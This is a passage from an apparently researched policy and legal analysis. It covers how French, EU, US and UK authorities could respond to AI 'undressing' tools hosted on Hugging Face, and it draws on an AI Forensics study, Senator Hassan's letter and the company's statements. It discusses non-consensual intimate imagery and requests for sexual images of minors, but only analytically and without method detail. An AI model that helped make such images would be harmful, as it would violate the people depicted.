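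Pharos could do less with the study, because the researchers' dummy Spaces produced no images to remove. The roughly 53 requests for sexual images of minors could still interest the police, because French law also punishes attempts to make such images. But AI Forensics logged no accounts or internet addresses, so investigators would have to ask Hugging Face whether it had kept any connection records.

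The referral would affect Hugging Face's exemption as a host only if an authority passed on specific information to the company, such as the address of an illegal Space.

El Haïry has taken a similar approach to France's main escort site, where some of the people advertised may be minors. She asked the public prosecutor and Arcom to shut it down, and it is now under investigation, according to ASH's *Prostitution de mineures*. Her referral may not have caused that investigation. The escort site is an easier target than Hugging Face, where most of the material has nothing to do with sex.

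France had been trying to ban undressing tools well before the study. With Spain, it proposed amending the AI Act to prohibit AI that makes sexual deepfakes. The French version also covered CSAM "whatever the nature or origin of the underlying content", according to Agence Europe's *France and Spain want to amend AI Act*. The final ban did not yet apply when El Haïry made her referral.

### The Commission's statement

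On 30 July the Commission said it was examining the findings and pointed to the DSA and to AI Act provisions taking effect on 2 August, as Brandstätter reported. Examining findings is not a formal stage under either law, and the Commission can do it for months without having to reach a decision.

It can't have meant the ban on nudification systems, because that was still four months away. Two other parts of the AI Act fit the date better, but neither would do much about undressing tools.

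The first, Article 50 on transparency, requires providers of image generators to mark their output in a way software can detect, although the Digital Omnibus gave older systems extra time. It also requires people who use AI professionally to disclose deepfakes. Neither duty would help the colleague in the three test cases, because a marked fake nude still humiliates her and the man who made it privately would not have to disclose anything. The Space's author, not Hugging Face, would usually have to mark the image.

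The second is the Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. TsunamIA's *Le hack qui a secoué Hugging Face* (2026), a French newsletter, also gave 2 August as the date when AI Act fines would start. The Commission more likely meant this power if it was thinking about enforcement. Some large image models may count as general-purpose, but the fines apply to the company that developed the model, and Hugging Face doesn't become a provider by storing someone else's model. Most of a provider's duties also concern documentation and copyright.

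The Commission's powers under the DSA were also limited because Hugging Face is not on the list of very large services. *Bruxelles s'apprête à classer ChatGPT et Roblox parmi les plateformes à risque* (Bada, 2026) put ChatGPT's search function at 120 million EU users and Roblox at 48 million. *L'Europe classe ChatGPT parmi ses services les plus surveillés* (Lellouche, 2026) reported that the Commission added both to the list a month later and classed ChatGPT as a search engine.

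X was already on the list when the Grok scandal began, and the Commission opened a formal investigation about a month later. French investigators also searched X's Paris office that winter as part of a criminal case. A criminal case does not depend on how many users a platform has, so prosecutors could in principle do the same to Hugging Face if they suspected a crime.

### Senator Hassan's questions

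Senator Margaret Hassan addressed her letter to Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's co-founder and chief executive. The letter, which the Joint Economic Committee published, contains five questions, several of them in parts.

She first asked about the company's practices on 28 July, when WIRED published its article. She asked what review and approval an image-editing Space went through before it opened to the public, and how the company checked that hosted tools followed its policies. She also asked how it detected and handled prompts that broke the rules, and whether it had additional safeguards against NCII and against sexual content involving minors.

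Hassan then asked what Hugging Face had since done about the findings, what its work on the "gap" involved and when that work would finish. She also asked how many Spaces or other tools the company had identified as capable of making NCII, and how many it had removed or taken other action against.

Hassan asked whether Hugging Face had tried to check prompts or outputs across the platform, what had stopped it, and whether it ran any automated filters. Her last two questions were which safeguards were the responsibility of Hugging Face, the Space's operator, the model's developer and any outside service provider, and how a person could tell Hugging Face that someone had used a hosted tool to make NCII of them.

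The request for the number of capable tools is difficult for Hugging Face to answer. If the company gave a number above zero, it would be admitting that it had identified particular Spaces, and a European authority could then ask why any still running after 2 December were lawful. If it answered zero, it would have to explain why AI Forensics found several with a simple automated test in August.

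An answer about the division of roles could also matter in court. A detailed description of how Spaces run might help Hugging Face's Section 230 defence but hurt its position under the AI Act, or the reverse.

Bouchaud and Semenzin complain that Hugging Face hosts undressing tools and also helps users compare, benchmark and optimise them. Hassan missed an opportunity by not asking about the site's posts and discussions, because a page that recommends such tools is much easier for a moderator to judge than an image editor without a filter.

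Hassan cites *Audio Deepfakes and the Regulation of the Landlords of Creativity*, a 2025 article by Bao Kham Chau and George He, which argues that whoever controls the infrastructure behind generative AI should take reasonable steps after learning of harmful activity. This standard is closer to the EU's rule for hosts than to Section 230, so Hassan would probably need new legislation to make it a legal duty.

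Hugging Face had no legal duty to answer Hassan's letter. Hassan, the committee's ranking member (the most senior member from the minority party), wrote in her own name. The Republican chairman and vice chairman received copies but did not sign. The committee studies the economy and can't send bills to a vote. Still, she could use the answers, or the lack of them, to argue for a bill, a hearing or an investigation by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

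A knowingly false answer could be riskier than no answer, because federal law punishes some false statements to Congress, though it is less clear that this covers a reply to one senator's letter. Hassan asked Hugging Face to reply to the committee by 20 August, so the company could have met the deadline without publishing anything.

### What Hugging Face said and did

Drawing on WIRED's article, Hassan wrote that Hugging Face had acknowledged a "gap" in the adoption of safeguards among some developers of image-editing tools and said it was working to address it. According to the letter, the company also said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the platform would not be technically possible.

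The first statement attributes the problem to developers' behaviour. Its phrase "some developers" seems an understatement, given how few filters AI Forensics found. Together, the two statements suggest that Hugging Face hoped to get more developers to add their own filters. That could help with Case A, the general image editor, but not with Case B, the Space advertised for undressing people.

A promise to work on a problem is hard to enforce. The FTC could perhaps call the promise deceptive if the company made it to reassure customers and then did nothing, but the agency would need to know what the company promised and to whom.

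ConductAtlas recorded no changes to Hugging Face's content policy up to October, so the company had not added a rule there requiring image editors to have a filter. It could have made changes elsewhere, such as in the software that runs Spaces. The automated test in August came only a week after the study, too soon to judge any longer-term project.

Many of the publicly known removals came after journalists asked questions. In its July 2026 statements, Hugging Face went further than in its 2025 reply to Transformer by conceding that something was missing from tools nobody had reported individually.

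The most recent evidence about enforcement concerns hacking tools rather than image tools. Stokel-Walker reported in November that Hugging Face's policy explicitly prohibits models designed to gain unauthorised access or write malicious code. The company had removed one such model in October, but another, which its page described as built for offensive cybersecurity, was still available. Its makers said they had tested its ability to produce keyloggers, which secretly record what someone types, and ransomware.

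A publisher who states such a purpose resembles the author in Case B, and a moderator could spot either by reading the page. The comparison is imperfect because some of these models may have legitimate uses in security testing. But if Hugging Face still missed or tolerated pages that stated their purpose this openly in November, it was probably not applying its rules on undressing tools consistently either.

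### Britain and possible cases elsewhere

Evidence of regulatory interest in Britain is weak. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident database, *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes*, mentions regulatory scrutiny in the EU and the UK but names no British step. The entry is also unreliable about the study, because it counts images of minors among those the tools produced, whereas the researchers tested only a picture of an invented adult woman. Ofcom had not publicly taken action against Hugging Face by early December.

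American authorities have seized websites that host deepfakes, according to The Next Web's *The EU is banning nudify apps* (2026). Seizure is a realistic threat to a site that exists to publish such images. A court would be very unlikely to let prosecutors seize all of Hugging Face, so they would have to target particular accounts or files, or prove that the company itself committed a crime.

Data protection authorities, state attorneys general and victims could also act without a referral. Early investigations and lawyers' letters are often confidential, so outsiders can't easily tell whether any of them has acted.

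Under the GDPR, a European data protection authority could order Hugging Face to change how it handles photographs and fine it up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The authority would first have to show that Hugging Face was responsible for the processing, which the company would dispute. In California, a public prosecutor could send the company evidence about a Space like the one in Case B, starting the 30-day period for the company to cut off service.

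The colleague could bring her own claim, but she would need evidence showing that someone had altered her photograph and which tool he had used, and the AI Forensics study can't provide it.
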